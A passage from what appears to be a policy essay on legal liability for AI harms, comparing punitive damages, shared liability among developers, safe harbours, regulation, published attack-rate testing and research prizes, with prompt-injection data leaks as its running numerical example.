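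The clinical trial example works only if a near miss is certain. Suppose the chance of one were only 10%. Weil suggests setting C_T to the harm the system actually did, which gives punitive damages of $2bn, but the developer would then expect to pay only $200m for a risk worth $2bn. If the court used the expected harm of $1m, as the formula requires, the damages would be $20bn, which a developer with $5bn could not pay.

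The proposal suits prompt injection better, because small accidents are likely to be much more common than catastrophes. Suppose 10,000 deployers use the same model, and 50 of them suffer a $10m leak each year despite both precautions. Each year there is also a 0.1% chance that one attack hits all of them and does $100bn of harm. A developer with $5bn could not pay the other $95bn, so N is 0.1% of $95bn, or $95m a year. Spreading this over the 50 leaks adds $1.9m to each $10m award.

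The rapid shutdown system described earlier would reduce the harm from such an attack to $10bn, but ordinary damages give the developer no reason to build it. With punitive damages, N would fall to $5m and the developer would save $90m a year, equal to the harm the system is expected to prevent.

Trout objects that courts would be guessing at the size of the risk, and that companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than better safeguards. If one side's expert put the chance of the mass attack at 0.01% and the other's put it at 1%, the punitive damages for each leak could range from $190,000 to $19m. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury can learn from how a particular system failed.

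American law is another obstacle, because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness and courts are reluctant to award large multiples of the compensation. The multiple is 200 in the clinical trial but only about 0.2 in the prompt injection example, so proving recklessness would be the greater difficulty there. Weil thinks state courts could drop the recklessness requirement, but legislation would give developers clearer warning.

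Developers might also try to prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. The formula partly deals with this, because the punitive damages for each small accident rise if such accidents become rarer while N stays the same. But a developer that prevented every small accident would never pay for the larger risk.

### Making rival developers share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a leading developer causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the other leading developers should cover the rest. The idea comes from American state insurance funds, in which insurers cover the unpaid claims of a failed member.

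Ramakrishnan's example of a developer with $5bn and a possible $200bn catastrophe shows how this could work. On its own, the developer chooses the basic safety regime, with a 1% chance of catastrophe, over the comprehensive one, with a 0.1% chance. The comprehensive regime would cost it $145m more after allowing for expected damages. Suppose four rivals could contribute $95bn between them. Their expected bill would be $950m a year under the basic regime and $95m under the comprehensive one, so they could pay the developer the $145m and still save $710m. If they shared the bill equally, each would save about $214m, so any one of them could pay the full $145m and still save money.

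This solution requires the rivals to know which safety regime the developer has chosen. They have more expertise than a typical customer, but developers guard their secrets from competitors. Friedman expects the companies to agree on safety practices, outside audits and the sharing of tools for detecting and preventing dangerous behaviour. Sharing research would become more attractive, because a tool that made a rival's model safer would also reduce the amount its inventor could expect to pay.

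Friedman would divide the bill according to each company's riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. Under such a formula, taking more care would not lower a company's share. Trout points out a similar weakness in the fees that American nuclear plants paid for government indemnity. The fees depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so running the plant more safely did not reduce them.

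Nuclear power also offers a precedent for sharing the cost. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers cover about the first $500m of damage from an American nuclear accident, the industry collectively covers about $13bn more, and the government covers the rest. Weil thinks this would be a poor model for AI because it relieves companies of the largest losses. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but no known set of rules would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe.

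A company might become less careful if its rivals will pay for its disasters. Friedman's main remedy is to make the rivals pay only after the responsible company has run out of money, so that it never pays less than it does now. The pool could still discourage competition, since a newcomer would have to share its larger rivals' risks.

Collusion is a more serious danger. Friedman would add an explicit exemption from antitrust law for safety agreements, but companies could use meetings about safety to agree to delay products, raise prices or set standards that newcomers can't meet. Legislators could limit the exemption to published agreements on testing, safeguards and shared research. Even then, a regulator would have to decide whether companies had agreed to delay a model for safety or for profit.

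This proposal would not affect the leaks in the worked example, because the developer can pay for them. It would matter for prompt injection only if one attack hit thousands of deployers.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets a published standard. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a plan to give some protection to companies that volunteer for certification by an independent body. An early version of California's SB 813 would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill became law on September 9, but the summary of the final version mentions no such protection.

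Other proposals would require less of developers in return for protection from liability. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports on an Illinois bill that would protect developers that published safety reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protection would cover disasters such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1bn of property damage. The Future of Life Institute proposes strict liability at almost the same threshold. The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) would give certain developers immunity, which VentureBeat describes as "transparency as the price of limited liability."

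A safe harbour can encourage only the precautions it requires. If the standard includes the developer's $4m programme, the developer will run it and the total cost will be $14m. If the standard requires only a report that costs $100,000, the developer will publish it and the total cost will be $20.1m. In both cases, the developer gains nothing by doing more, such as refusing a risky customer or paying for research into the remaining risk.

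Standards for prompt injection can also become outdated quickly. A developer certified on the basis of Claude Opus 5's July result against Gray Swan's automated attacker could have kept its legal protection long after a stronger version of the attacker made that result almost meaningless.

Supporters can reply that companies need to know in advance what the law expects, and that courts are poor judges of technical safety. A short-lived certificate, renewed only after testing with new attacks, would partly answer the objection. A presumption of care is less risky than full immunity, because victims could still win by showing that the developer knew its certificate was out of date. But outsiders would still bear the harm that remains despite good care, unless a public fund paid for it.

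### Safety rules alongside liability

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell says that whether liability or regulation works better depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability makes use of what companies know about their own risks, while regulation works even when a company has no money or its victims can't identify it.

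Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the first three into a formal model. A liable company chooses its care x to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

In this model, a company takes too little care if a victim might not sue or if the company's assets are less than the harm. A regulator can demand more care, but it doesn't know how much harm each company could cause, so it has to set one standard for everyone. The best single standard is the level of care that would suit a company posing the average risk, which is too strict for safer companies and too lenient for more dangerous ones.

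Suppose that half of the 100 deployers hold sensitive records, so that a leak at one of them does $19m of harm, while a leak at one of the others does $1m. The average is still $10m, and the developer is running its programme. Permission limits are worth having only at the 50 deployers that hold sensitive records.

| Deployers' assets | Total cost with liability alone | Total cost if every deployer must adopt limits |
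|---|---|---|
| $1m each | $14m | $11m |
| $10m each | $10.25m | $11m |

If each deployer has $1m, none adopts the limits voluntarily, so a rule requiring all of them to do so saves $3m. If each has $10m, the more dangerous half adopt the limits voluntarily, and the rule wastes $750,000 by making the other half adopt them too.

Shavell finds that it is usually best to use both regulation and liability, with a lower regulatory standard than if regulation were used alone, because liability leads the more dangerous companies to do more than the minimum. But if companies have very few assets or victims rarely sue, liability adds nothing, and the standard should be as high as under regulation alone. Many small deployers are in that position, but large developers usually are not, at least for ordinary leaks.

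A permission rule for deployers works well with strict liability for developers because an inspector can check an agent's permissions, while the developer knows better than any inspector what might make its model safer. The "rule of two" described earlier could serve as the permission rule, with exceptions for agents that handle nothing sensitive.

The combination works only if victims can trace leaks. Once deployers have adopted the limits, the developer's programme pays for itself only if victims recover at least 80% of their losses. If they recovered only half, the developer would skip the programme and the total would be $12m. Doubling the damages in successful cases would restore the incentive. The law could also require deployers to keep records of what their agents read and did, so that more victims could prove their case.

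Weil warns that prescriptive rules are good at spreading known precautions but do little to make companies look for new ones. Strict liability for the developer reduces this problem, because the developer still saves money if it finds a better precaution. Rules can also be too expensive. In Tsoy's model, an overly strict rule may lead deployers to stop using an AI model or its developer to leave the market.

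### Publishing attack rates and paying for research

Publishing the results of independent tests would help deployers choose a safer model, but only if they had a reason to want one. Deployers with only $1m each to lose would not pay for the developer's programme even if they knew exactly how well it worked. Reliable test results could persuade them to pay for it if they had to pay for all the harm.

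Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that California must set up a register of AI auditors by 2029. Their audits will assess the internal controls companies need to comply with state law, so they may not reveal how often attacks succeed. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed the laws, arguing that a separate Californian system could add to the confusion while national and international standards are still developing.

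To produce useful figures, testers would have to keep changing their attacks and report results separately for tasks such as reading email and operating a computer. They would also have to test the product that customers receive, including any older model that answers when a filter blocks the newer one. Each deployer would prefer to leave the $1m test to the others, so a government could pay for it and publish the results.

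Safety research needs separate funding because the company that does it can't collect most of its value. Other developers can often copy a better defence once someone discovers it. Weil therefore supports prizes and public subsidies for safety research, in addition to liability.

Strict liability would greatly reduce the prize needed to motivate a developer. The $4m research project described earlier has a one-in-four chance of removing the remaining risk for five years. A careful developer under a negligence rule gains nothing from success, so it would need a prize of at least $16m to cover the cost. A strictly liable developer responsible for a quarter of all accidents would expect the project to save it about $3.1m in damages, so it would need a prize of only $3.5m. Success would prevent $50m of harm, so even the $16m prize would be worth offering.

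The government could instead pay part of the cost of safety work as companies do it. In Tsoy's model, subsidies should go to deployers if they do some safety training of their own, and to the developer if they don't. The second case is more common for prompt injection. If β is 1 and ρ is one half, Tsoy's formulas imply that halving the developer's cost of safety training would reduce avoidable accidents per sale by about 21%. Unlike fines and strict standards, subsidies increase companies' profits, so they are less likely to drive a developer out of the market. Taxes on the companies that benefit could fund part of the subsidies.

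Unlike a subsidy, which pays for effort, a prize pays only for success, so its organisers have to define success. They could require a design to withstand new attacks for a year while completing nearly as many tasks as an undefended agent, so that it can't win by stopping only old attacks or by making the agent useless. They should also require the winner to license the design cheaply, since otherwise it would protect only people whose data is handled by the winner's customers.
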